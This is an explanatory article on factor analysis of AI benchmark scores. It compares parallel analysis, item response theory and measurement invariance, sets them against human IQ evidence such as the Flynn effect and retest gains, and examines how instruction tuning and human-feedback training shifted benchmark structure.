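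In the transition stage of the example, the first two eigenvalues are 3.00 and 0.71. Parallel analysis would keep only the first component, even though the training gain is real, because the second eigenvalue from random data is close to 1. With these four benchmarks, the gain would have to exceed about 3.1 standard deviations for parallel analysis to keep the second component. Adding benchmarks also helps. With four tests of each kind instead of two, a gain of two standard deviations produces a second eigenvalue of 1.28. That is enough in a very large sample, but with only a few dozen models, random tables often produce a second eigenvalue that high.

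Another version of parallel analysis uses only the variance that benchmarks share, as factor analysis does. With this version, the chance level in a large sample is near 0, and the second eigenvalue in the four-benchmark example is about 0.5, so it would detect the second factor. The number of "real" factors a study finds can therefore depend on which version it used. Even if the second factor is detected, four benchmarks would be too few to estimate both factors, because they provide only six correlations and a two-factor solution without further assumptions has seven free loadings.

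Another way to check a factor structure is to test its predictions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each structure to a sample of individual questions, then used it to predict answers they had held back. One structure had a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark, which represents whatever that benchmark's questions share after the general factor is removed. A more flexible version also let the specific factors correlate.

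The flexible version fitted slightly better, with an RMSEA of 0.04 against 0.05, but it predicted the held-back answers much worse. Hardy and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.77 for the flexible version and 0.95 for the simpler one. The extra correlations had apparently captured chance patterns in the sample. A new factor reported after a change in training is more convincing if it also improves predictions of scores that the analyst left out.

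### Samples that can mislead

Small samples are the most basic problem. Suppose the true correlation between knowledge and mathematics falls from 0.81 before the change to 0.57 during the transition, as in the example, and an analyst has 30 models from each period. The estimate for the transition group could easily be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.77. A standard significance test would detect the fall only about two times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 70 models in each group. Period-by-period studies such as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* have this problem because few models belong to any one period.

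Desai and colleagues reproduced all but one of their results in both halves of their sample, and the exception shows the same thing. They tested whether OR-Bench, which measures how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests, correlates more closely with other tests of over-refusal than with capability tests. The difference between the correlations was nearly the same size in the older and newer models, but with half as many models in each analysis, it was no longer statistically significant.

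Studying individual questions instead of whole benchmarks gives far more data per model but doesn't increase the number of models. This approach, item response theory (IRT), fits an S-shaped curve to each question, much as Epoch AI does to each benchmark. It needs at least one parameter per question, and Federiakin points out that there are more benchmark questions than language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest psychometric analysis of safety tests to date, covers 192 models.

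Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested item response theory (IRT) on simulated scores, where the true values are known. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and compared four ways of estimating IRT models under 18,000 conditions. Classical estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question parameters when there were few AI models, or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Capabilities are likely to depart from a bell curve while a new training method is being adopted, because models trained with and without it form separate clusters.

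Whether a sample is large enough depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 models of varied capability were enough for stable estimates of question difficulty when each model attempted each question up to 32 times. Repeated attempts reduce the noise in each model's score, but they help much less with a correlation across models, which is still calculated from 12 data points. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reports that Jiang and colleagues found poor estimates of question parameters with 30 models, and follows their advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model. If the analysis can't recover the values used in the simulation, there is little reason to trust its results on real data.

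Pooling models from several years gives a larger sample but can hide a change in factor structure or create a false one. General progress raises every correlation, and so does variation in model size, which Hardy and colleagues link to about 40 per cent of the variance in leaderboard scores. Subtracting each period's average from its scores, as Meredith did for men and women, removes the average differences between periods. It also removes the evidence about intercepts, so an analyst needs the original scores as well.

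Restricting a study to the best recent models lowers the correlations between benchmarks. If the factor values in the original four-benchmark example had half their original spread, the correlations would fall from 0.81 to 0.52 and the first component share from 86 to 64 per cent, even though the loadings and intercepts would be the same. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) similarly argues that tests correlate only when their questions vary enough in difficulty to separate the test-takers. If a general factor seems to weaken among frontier models, the reason may just be that those models are so similar.

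Benchmarks that have become too easy also weaken correlations. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) examined one safety benchmark on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95 per cent. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Federiakin instead used a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near its ends, so that a rise from 95 to 98 per cent counts about as much as one from 50 to 72. This fits the factor equation better, because raw scores cannot exceed 100 per cent but the equation's predictions can. But it also magnifies small differences near 100 per cent, which may be due to a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions.

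Missing scores are harder to correct for. Stanford AIMS Lab advises using a method that accounts for why they are missing. For example, developers may leave out benchmarks on which their models do badly. Suppose that in the transition stage of the example, nobody had tested the newly trained models on mathematics and code, and the analyst filled the gaps using the old factor equation. The second factor would disappear from the results because the filled-in scores would not reflect the new training.

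A leaderboard may also contain far fewer independent models than entries, because many entries are fine-tuned versions or mixtures of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. Ignoring it makes estimates look more precise than they are and gives the largest families too much influence on the factors. If 1,000 entries came from 20 base models with 50 versions each, and scores within a family correlated at 0.8, the average score would be about as precise as one from 25 independent models. Desai and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole model families when they calculate margins of error.

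Changes in the tests can look like changes in the models. In the same study, one could predict the correlation between two benchmarks better from whether both used an AI judge to score answers than from whether they were meant to measure the same concept. If evaluators replace multiple-choice tests with AI-judged ones just as a new training method spreads, the factors may change for either reason.

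Tests of AI agents add another complication because their results also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and retries. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models that Bulut analysed appeared in only one scaffold. Across all runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38 per cent of the variance in ability. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, scaffolds accounted for an estimated 14 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 per cent.

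The effect of a new training method is similarly hard to isolate when nearly all the models trained with it are also newer, larger and tested with better tools. Comparing several versions of one base model removes the differences in pretraining and size. DeepSeek did this when it published scores for each stage of R1's training. But a handful of versions is too few to estimate a factor structure, which still requires a large sample.

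## What do rising human test scores show about gains without general ability?

Human test scores can rise a long way without a matching rise in general ability. Psychologists have closely studied two such cases, the Flynn effect (the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next) and the gains people make when they retake a test or receive coaching for it. In both cases, scores rise much more on some tests than on others, in a pattern that a rise in the general factor alone can't explain. Retest gains probably have little to do with general ability. The Flynn effect is harder to interpret, and part of it may well be a real improvement.

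### The size of the Flynn effect

Publishers of IQ tests periodically reset the scoring so that the average is 100 again, with a standard deviation of 15. This hid the rise in scores until James Flynn documented it in the 1980s. Researchers can detect the rise by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test and finding that they score lower on the new one, or by giving the same test to people born at different times.

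In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall IQ rose by 0.28 points a year. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41 points a year, while crystallised intelligence, which covers vocabulary and other learned knowledge, rose by 0.21. Over fifty years, those rates add up to about 20 points for fluid tests and 10 for crystallised ones.

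The rise in scores was never steady, and it has slowed in recent decades. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found that scores fell in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

Test scores have probably risen more than ability has. At 0.28 points a year, a person of average ability in 1909 would score about 72 on the norms of a century later, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that the average adult of 1909 was that impaired. Proposed causes of the rise include better nutrition, less lead in the blood, smaller families, more schooling and greater familiarity with tests. Some of these could improve ability, while familiarity with tests might raise only the scores.

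### Do the tests measure the same thing in each generation?

If a rise in ability explains the whole gain, loadings and intercepts should be the same in every generation. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked this for five intelligence tests in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* They had original data for three Dutch tests: an adult Wechsler scale (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1994) and a children's test (1982 to 1992). They also reanalysed published results from Danish conscripts and Estonian schoolchildren.

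Measurement invariance did not hold between generations. Some subtests showed uniform bias, a change in the intercept of the factor equation.

This rules out a rise in the measured abilities as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that those abilities stayed the same. A gain on a subtest can come from both a higher intercept and a higher factor value, and the analysis by Wicherts and colleagues is consistent with that combination.

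### The method of correlated vectors

Invariance tests need the correlations among subtests in both generations, which older studies often didn't publish. A simpler method, the method of correlated vectors, needs only each subtest's loading on the general factor and its average gain in standard deviations. The analyst puts the loadings in one list and the gains in another, and correlates the two lists, or "vectors." The psychologist Arthur Jensen developed the method while studying why average scores differ between Black and White Americans, a much-disputed question, and others later applied it to the Flynn effect.

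The reasoning follows from the factor equation. If loadings stay the same, the gain on each subtest is:

gain = change in intercept + loading × change in factor

When only the factor changes, subtests with higher loadings gain more, and the correlation between loadings and gains is +1. Suppose an IQ test has five subtests with the hypothetical loadings below. In the first column of gains, general ability rises by half a standard deviation. In the second, people only get used to the tasks, which helps most on the subtests with low loadings. In the third, both happen.

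| Subtest | Loading | Ability only | Practice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Block design | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Picture completion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Coding (matching symbols) | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with loadings | | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column shows the main weakness of the method, which is that the correlation doesn't measure how much of the gain came from general ability. General ability accounts for half of the average gain there, yet the correlation is −1, the same as when ability hasn't changed at all. If practice had instead added 0.30 to every subtest, general ability would still account for half of the average gain, but the correlation would be +1. Adding the same amount to every subtest doesn't change the correlation, which depends on which source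 of gain varies more across subtests.

An invariance test is stricter. With a single factor and unchanged intercepts, each subtest's gain divided by its loading must equal the change in the factor, so this ratio must be the same for every subtest. In the "ability only" column, the ratio is always 0.5. In the last column, it ranges from 0.63 for vocabulary to 1.75 for coding, so the test would detect that something besides the factor had changed.

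### Retesting and coaching

Retesting is the clearest case of a gain without general ability (g). In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier combined 64 studies in which 26,990 people took a Dutch, British or American IQ battery twice. After statistical corrections, the correlation between a test's g loading and its score gain was −1.00, and the researchers concluded that the gains contained no g.

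The worked example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation alone. It is still plausible, largely because people usually take the second test within weeks or months of the first. That is too soon for their general ability to have changed much, but they have already seen the instructions and the types of question.

The same paper looked at coaching. People in South Africa took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which they complete abstract patterns, then learned strategies for solving these puzzles and took the test again. The more closely a question was related to g, the smaller the gain tended to be (a correlation of −0.39). After the training, the questions were less closely related to g, and people with low initial scores gained the most.

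If coaching teaches people the rule behind a puzzle, their scores will depend less on whatever ability they previously needed to work it out. That would explain why gains from coaching tend not to carry over to other tests. But score ceilings could produce some of the same results, because they weaken correlations and leave people who start near the maximum little room to improve. Chance also matters, because people who were unlucky on the first test will on average do better on the second even without coaching.

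Armstrong and Woodley (2014) connect retest gains with the Flynn effect and point out that the IQ gains of adopted children are also larger on subtests with low loadings. A child who moves to a better home may gain far more than familiarity with tests, so a negative correlation between gains and loadings is poor evidence that an improvement is superficial.

### What the method found for the Flynn effect

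te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, in *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, applied the method to two Dutch test batteries with large samples, and found small to modest negative correlations. They then combined all the studies they could find that had at least seven subtests. The resulting meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), covers 11 sets of results from five papers, with 16,663 people in total. The corrected correlation was −0.38.

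The correlation of −0.38 is much weaker than the −1.00 for retesting. Subtests with lower loadings tended to gain somewhat more, but differences in loadings account for only about a seventh of the variation in gains (−0.38 squared is 0.14). By this measure, the Flynn effect doesn't look like just a practice effect on a large scale.

The large samples of people also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They give precise estimates of gains and loadings, but each correlation has only as many data points as there are subtests. If we treat a battery's seven subtests as a random sample of those it could have included, a true correlation of −0.38 could easily appear as anything from −0.88 to 0.52. Combining studies helps, but there are only 11 results, and batteries often contain similar subtests.

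The choice of subtests also affects the loadings. A battery with many verbal subtests produces a general factor that leans towards verbal ability, so verbal subtests get high loadings. Since verbal scores rose slowly in the twentieth century, the correlation between loadings and gains is then negative. A battery with mostly abstract puzzles could give the opposite result. Raven's matrices, an abstract puzzle test that many psychologists regard as one of the best single measures of g, showed some of the largest gains.

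Researchers who use the method reply that they can correct for several of these problems. Errors in the loadings or gains weaken the correlation, and so does a battery whose loadings are all similar, so the meta-analyses adjust for both. The adjustments can be large. If the gains have a reliability of 0.6 and the loadings 0.9, an observed correlation of −0.60 becomes −0.82. These researchers can also point out that results were broadly consistent across batteries and countries. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of noise, but not to the objection from the worked example, because even a perfectly measured correlation of −1 would be compatible with a substantial rise in general ability.

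### Later studies

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by estimating the rise in the general factor and the extra gains on particular subtests in the same model. The study used data on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more of three successive versions of a Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999, at ages from 7 to 15. The researchers could therefore compare children born at different times and see how scores fell when a new version came in.

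The general factor rose about 3.1 IQ points a decade. The researchers then let each subtest in turn gain more or less than its loading on that factor implied, and eight of the eleven did. Coding rose about 3.25 points a decade more than expected, and Vocabulary about 3.25 points less. Subtests with pictures and puzzles generally gained more than expected, and verbal subtests gained less.

These figures depend on the other subtests. The estimate of Vocabulary's deviation depends on the assumption that the other ten subtests rose in proportion to their loadings, although most of them didn't. The single-factor model also fitted poorly by some measures of fit. Its CFI, which compares it with a model in which all the subtests are unrelated, was about 0.62, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. So the 3.1 points are better read as an average gain, weighted by loading, than as a clean measurement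 of g.

Whether verbal or non-verbal IQ rose more depended partly on how the gains were measured. Non-verbal IQ generally rose more when gains were measured by the fall in scores on new versions of a test. When people were compared by year of birth, verbal IQ rose slightly more, by 3.12 points a decade compared with 2.93 for non-verbal IQ, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

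Other researchers have asked whether the general factor weakened as scores rose. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study of representative Austrian samples. Scores rose on every subtest over periods of up to 19 years, while the correlations among subtests weakened by up to 7 per cent. They suggest that people have become more specialised, like a decathlete who concentrates on one event. The athlete's total may rise at first, but the result in that event becomes a poorer guide to results in the other nine.

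Oberleiter and colleagues' own data came from 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers assessed between 1992 and 2016. They found gains on most subtests but no consistent change in the general factor's share of the variance. The sample is small for detecting a change of a few per cent, and the air force had already selected these people for ability, so a weakening of the general factor in the wider population could have gone unnoticed.

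Neither result settles whether general ability rose. Giangrande and colleagues point out that the strength of the correlations among subtests doesn't directly indicate the average level of g.

### The case that part of the gain is real

Critics have called Flynn gains "hollow" because they don't follow the loadings on g. Giangrande and colleagues reject this for two reasons. The first is that g is a statistical summary of test scores, not intelligence itself. According to mutualism, for instance, separate abilities correlate because they help one another develop, with no single ability underlying them. If that theory is right, there is no reason to expect real gains to match the loadings.

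Their second reason is that a change can matter even if it doesn't track g. Iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome and brain injury all harm thinking, and the damage across subtests doesn't closely match their g loadings either. Nobody concludes that the harm is unreal, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss an improvement because it has the same kind of profile.

The second argument is strong, though it supports a narrower claim than "people became generally more intelligent". Someone who has become much better at finding abstract patterns has gained a real skill that may be useful outside the test. But a psychologist couldn't use an equation from 1950 to predict that person's vocabulary from their score on Raven's matrices. The failures of invariance mainly concern whether a gain carries over to other tests, rather than whether it is valuable.

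### How far the comparison with AI holds

Average scores rise over generations of both people and models, and they rise faster on some tests than on others. Coaching people for a test resembles task preparation, which is how much a developer trained a model on the kind of task in a benchmark. Given the human evidence, it is reasonable to expect that intercepts will shift between model generations, and that heavy practice on a type of task may make scores on it less informative about other abilities.

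AI developers choose what to improve, which is a big difference from the human case. Children in the 1970s weren't brought up to be good at block design, so the gain on that subtest was a side effect of other changes in their lives. AI companies select training tasks and watch benchmark scores as they go, so they can raise a benchmark with a high loading as easily as one with a low loading. ARC, a set of school science questions, had the highest loading in Federiakin's analysis of the old Open LLM Leaderboard. If developers had trained mainly on similar questions, gains would have correlated positively with loadings, and the method of correlated vectors would have wrongly indicated a general improvement.

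The method also works best when loadings differ a lot, and those of AI benchmarks often don't. In Burnham's component analysis for Epoch AI, the listed weights on the first component run from 0.19 to 0.30, so a rise in general capability should raise the most responsive benchmark only about 1.6 times as much as the least responsive one. Suppose the weights are evenly spread over that range and general capability raises scores by one standard deviation on average. Gains from general capability would then range from 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. If targeted training makes individual gains vary by a further half a standard deviation, unrelated to the weights, the expected correlation between weights and gains is only about 0.25, even though the general factor produced all of the average gain. With fifteen or twenty benchmarks, an analyst couldn't distinguish that correlation from zero.

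DeepSeek's models show how easily the result can change. For the four benchmarks in the six-model matrix, the correlation between the weights on the first component and the gains from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 is −0.34. This is close to the figure for the Flynn effect, but it means almost nothing, because swapping only the weights for mathematics (0.53) and programming (0.48) would change the correlation to about 0.9. Adding or removing a couple of models could easily change the weights by as much as this swap does.

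In retest studies, people's general ability hardly changes between the two tests, whereas a new AI model usually differs from the last one in several ways at once. But AI researchers can train copies of one base model differently and compare them, which psychologists can't do with people. If training one copy on mathematics also improves its answers to law questions, and training another copy in the same way on unrelated material doesn't, the improvement came from the mathematics. This comparison gives much more direct evidence of transfer than a correlation between loadings and gains.

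## Did instruction tuning and human-feedback training change how benchmarks relate?

Instruction tuning and human-feedback training raised models' scores on some benchmarks relative to others, so they changed intercepts. Whether they also changed loadings is much less clear, because the largest study assumed that base and tuned models have the same loadings, and the main attempt to analyse the two groups separately didn't formally compare their loadings.

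### The "alignment tax"

OpenAI noticed from the start that these training methods affected benchmarks unevenly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives scores for the largest GPT-3 model and for versions of it after different kinds of training. HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers. DROP scores are F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

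| | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning | Human feedback added | Human feedback with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Most of the fall on DROP came with instruction tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Mixing ordinary text back into the last stage of training more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag but barely helped on DROP. A single factor with positive loadings on both benchmarks can't raise one score while lowering the other, so something else in the factor equation must have changed. Some of the DROP loss may come from answer style, since extra words lower F1. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences can score lower even if its reading comprehension is as good as before.

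When training a model to behave as people want makes it worse at other tasks, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured it by comparing an open model with three billion parameters before and after human-feedback training. The tests covered common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

The size of the tax depends on the training data and method. *FLASK* (2023), which scores separate skills, compared the open model Vicuna-13B with a version given further human-feedback training. Logical thinking improved and the other skills got worse, possibly because the new data were of lower quality than the original instruction-tuning data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered a base model's scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points. Reinforcement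 learning on the same base model left those scores essentially unchanged.

### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI published a broader comparison in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base model averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model averaged 74.0 per cent after human-feedback training. OpenAI concluded that this training had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

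Scores on individual exams changed more. The quantitative section of the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, rose from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent, and a chemistry olympiad from 51.7 to 63.3. SAT mathematics fell from 91.4 to 86.2 and SAT writing from 90.9 to 84.1. These shifts could be mostly noise. The GRE gain amounts to four more right answers out of 40, and it would be odd for training to raise scores on one school-level mathematics test while lowering them on another.

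The stable average suggests that GPT-4's general factor value hardly changed. Intercepts could still have shifted, since gains on some exams could cancel losses on others, and an analyst can't estimate loadings from one pair of models. OpenAI also left out free-response questions because how it collected those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That was reasonable for measuring capability, but it excluded the questions where tuning was most likely to affect scores.

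### InstructGPT's factor scores

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling. For comprehension the correlation was 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.13 to 0.54, so there may be no relationship at all. These correlations compare models from different companies. Comparing each GPT-3 model with the InstructGPT model of the same size gives a clearer picture (factor scores, in standard deviations):

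| Size (billions of parameters) | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | −2.22 to −2.02 | −0.51 to −4.00 | −0.57 to −0.54 |
| 6.7 | −1.38 to −1.20 | −0.14 to −1.65 | −0.57 to −0.58 |
| 13 | −0.34 to −0.19 | 0.10 to −0.99 | −0.44 to −0.49 |
| 175 (text-davinci-003) | 0.69 to 1.21 | 0.13 to 0.47 | −0.02 to 3.58 |

The three smaller InstructGPT models got worse at language modelling and no better at reasoning, while the largest, text-davinci-003, got much better at reasoning without any decline. Excluding the three smaller models shrinks the correlation between instruction tuning and language modelling from −0.50 to about −0.16. The average effect of tuning across the 29 models is therefore a poor description of both the small models and the large ones. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 more than two years after GPT-3, so other changes may also have contributed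 to its reasoning score.

### Six possible structures for 4,000 models

Hardy and colleagues had a far larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with individual answers from more than 4,000 entries on six benchmarks. Four have already come up: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval and competition mathematics. The other two are GPQA (graduate-level questions written by experts) and MuSR, which tests whether a model can combine several pieces of information without strict formal logic.

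The six benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so the researchers compared the six structures on hundreds of small samples of questions and combined the results. A lower RMSEA means a closer fit, and a higher AUC means better predictions.

| Structure | How it explains the correlations | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, with no links between them | 0.09 | 0.95 |
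| One general factor | A single factor behind every question | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor that acts only through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, with correlations allowed | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus an uncorrelated specific factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, with correlations allowed between specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

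Independent factors predict held-back answers as well as the bifactor structure does, but they can't explain why benchmarks correlate. The bifactor structure does well on both measures, and the researchers used it for the rest of their analysis. In this structure, two factors determine a model's chance of answering a question correctly:

log-odds of a correct answer = general loading × general factor + specific loading × specific factor − difficulty

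Log-odds are 0 when the chance is 50 per cent and rise as the chance rises. The specific factor for IFEval, for instance, measures whether a model follows formatting instructions better or worse than expected from its general level.

The specific factors don't cleanly measure separate abilities. When Hardy's team assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the bifactor structure, the fit worsened only slightly, with RMSEA rising from 0.049 to 0.058, so much of the good fit comes from the structure's flexibility. Scores on the specific factors also contain a lot of measurement error. On held-back data, their reliability was 0.68 for IFEval and only 0.29 for MuSR, where 1 would mean no error.

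### Relating the factors to size and tuning

To find out which kinds of model score high on each factor, the researchers used a latent regression. It estimates the factors from the answers and, in the same model, relates them to facts about each leaderboard entry:

factor value = size slope × log₁₀(parameters) + category + chat template + architecture + contributor + remainder

The category is a label such as "pretrained" or "chat". The chat template is the set of markers that formats a question as a conversation. The architecture term records whether a model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The contributor term allows for lasting differences between the accounts that submitted models. It explained about 3 per cent of the variance in factor values.

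Each estimate comes with a slope reliability:

slope reliability = slope² ÷ (slope² + variance of the slope across samples of questions)

A reliability near 1 means the estimate is large compared with how much it varies from sample to sample. The table gives reliabilities in brackets. Its last column, calculated from the others, compares a chat model tested with a template to a pretrained model of the same size tested without one.

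| Factor | Tenfold increase in size | Chat template | Chat category | Pretrained category | Chat with template minus pretrained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) | −1.05 (0.64) | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.08 |
| IFEval | −0.08 (0.39) | 1.82 (0.99) | −0.84 (0.72) | −0.86 (0.91) | 1.84 |
| MuSR | 0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) | 0.52 (0.36) | 0.70 (0.80) | −1.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.29 (0.86) | −0.92 (0.79) | −0.61 (0.87) | −0.02 |
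| GPQA | 0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) | 0.42 (0.37) | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.08 (0.19) | −0.31 (0.14) | −0.40 (0.35) | 0.17 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.00) | −0.02 |

Model size is related mainly to the general factor, and to some extent to the specific factor for MMLU-Pro, which fits the idea that larger models store more knowledge. It has almost no relationship with the IFEval factor. The slope relating size to the IFEval factor has low reliability (0.39) because it is close to zero, not because it is poorly known. It varies by only about 0.1 from one sample of questions to another, but even that is large compared with the slope itself.

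The chat template shows nearly the opposite pattern. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering an IFEval question correctly and the same chance on a MuSR question, and that each question has loadings of 1 on both of its factors. Ten times the parameters would raise these chances to about 73 per cent for IFEval and 75 per cent for MuSR. Using a chat template instead would raise the IFEval chance to about 83 per cent and lower the MuSR chance to about 22 per cent.

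The MuSR result is much less certain than the IFEval one. Its slope reliability of 0.47 implies that the estimate of −1.03 varies by about 1.1 between samples of questions. If that variation follows a bell curve, roughly one sample in six would give a positive slope.

Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions better may slightly impair flexible reasoning, a possible alignment tax. There is some support for this in the pretrained category, which is reliably associated with low values on the IFEval factor and high values on the MuSR factor. But the evidence for a loss of reasoning is weak because, apart from the unstable template slope, it rests only on MuSR, whose questions measure its specific factor poorly.

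### What the coefficients compare

The paper doesn't state what baseline its category coefficients are relative to. Hugging Face's *FAQ* describes five categories: pretrained, continuously pretrained, fine-tuned, chat, and merged models. Each has its own coefficient, so the baseline must be some other label, perhaps a small or unusual group. The chat models' coefficient of −1.05 on the general factor therefore doesn't mean that chat training lowered general ability. Pretrained models have an even lower coefficient, −1.19.

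Subtracting one category from another, as in the table's last column, removes the baseline. A chat model with a template and a pretrained model without one differ by only −0.08 on the general factor but by 1.84 on the IFEval factor. The general-factor result agrees with OpenAI's finding for GPT-4. The published figures alone aren't enough to calculate margins of error for these differences.

The chat template is also partly a test setting. According to Hugging Face, whoever submits a model can choose to use a template, and it switches on automatically for chat models. The template's coefficient therefore mixes the effects of tuning with the effects of asking questions in a conversational format. The regression can't separate these well because they nearly always occur together. Among models with the same template setting, the chat and pretrained categories differ by only 0.02 on the IFEval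 factor. This small difference can't mean that chat training has no effect on the factor, because few pretrained models would benefit from a format they were never trained to use. Testing the same chat models on MuSR with and without a template would show how much of the apparent loss comes from the format.

These coefficients are not causal effects, as the researchers warn, because models were not randomly assigned to be tuned. Developers choose which base models to tune and which results to submit, and the labels they attach may be wrong. If people mostly tuned base models that already had an unusual profile, that profile would appear in the regression as an effect of tuning. The contributor term corrects only for differences shared by all of an account's submissions.

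### Different factor values or different loadings?

The regression estimates how much factor values differ between tuned and untuned models. It doesn't test whether loadings differ, because it gives each question the same general loading, specific loading and difficulty for all models. Tuning can therefore change a model's predicted answers only by changing its factor values. Hardy and colleagues also plotted performance against size separately for each type of model, but those plots use the same loadings for every type.

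The results do imply different intercepts if a simpler equation predicts a model's expected IFEval score from the general factor alone. Two models with the same general factor value will then have different expected scores if only one is a chat model tested with a template. A higher value on the IFEval factor acts as a higher intercept in this equation, so scalar invariance fails.

Differences like these also change correlations when analysts pool the two groups. Suppose half the models are chat models with templates and half are pretrained models without them, and that within each half the IFEval and MuSR factors are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The differences of 1.84 and −1.21 would produce a correlation of about −0.35 in the pooled sample. Hardy's team found that their candidate structures tended to predict too strong a relationship between MuSR and IFEval questions, and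 this pair showed the most significant error of that kind. Pooling could explain the error, but the team didn't check whether it disappears within each group.

A separate breakdown of benchmark scores supports this result. The type of model and how it was tested accounted for about 2 per cent of the variance by raising or lowering scores in general, and another 5 per cent by affecting some benchmarks differently from others. Both shares are small, but tuning seems to be more closely associated with a model's relative scores across benchmarks than with its overall level.

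If tuning changed the loadings instead, the gap between base and tuned models would vary with the general factor. Suppose that a one-unit increase in the factor raises IFEval scores by 5 points for base models and 15 for tuned ones, because base models often ignore the instruction however capable they are. If the gap is 20 points at the factor's zero point, it is 10 points one unit below zero and 30 points one unit above. A regression with shared loadings would estimate roughly the average gap, so its forecasts for the strongest tuned models would be too low. To detect this, an analyst would have to let loadings differ between the groups and check whether predictions improve.

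### Separate analyses of base and tuned models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed base and tuned models separately in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, leaving out tuned models to avoid complications. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together about 97 per cent. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

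In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis for instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They found that three components explained 98.6 per cent of the variance, and they describe the patterns as similar to those for base models. This is the most direct evidence that tuning did not change the broad structure. A large change, such as mathematics scores no longer rising with scores for other skills, would probably have been visible.

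The comparison is still loose. The tuned group contained only 27 models, ranging from the weak Dolly-v2 to GPT-4, and a wide range of ability strengthens the first component. This group also lacked scores on one of the eight benchmarks, and three components naturally explain more of the variance in seven benchmarks than in eight. For the proprietary models, most scores came from the companies' own reports, so test conditions may have differed. Ruan and colleagues also didn't test whether the loadings were equal in the two groups. Three components can explain nearly the same share of variance in both groups even if a benchmark such as TruthfulQA depends on those components differently in each.

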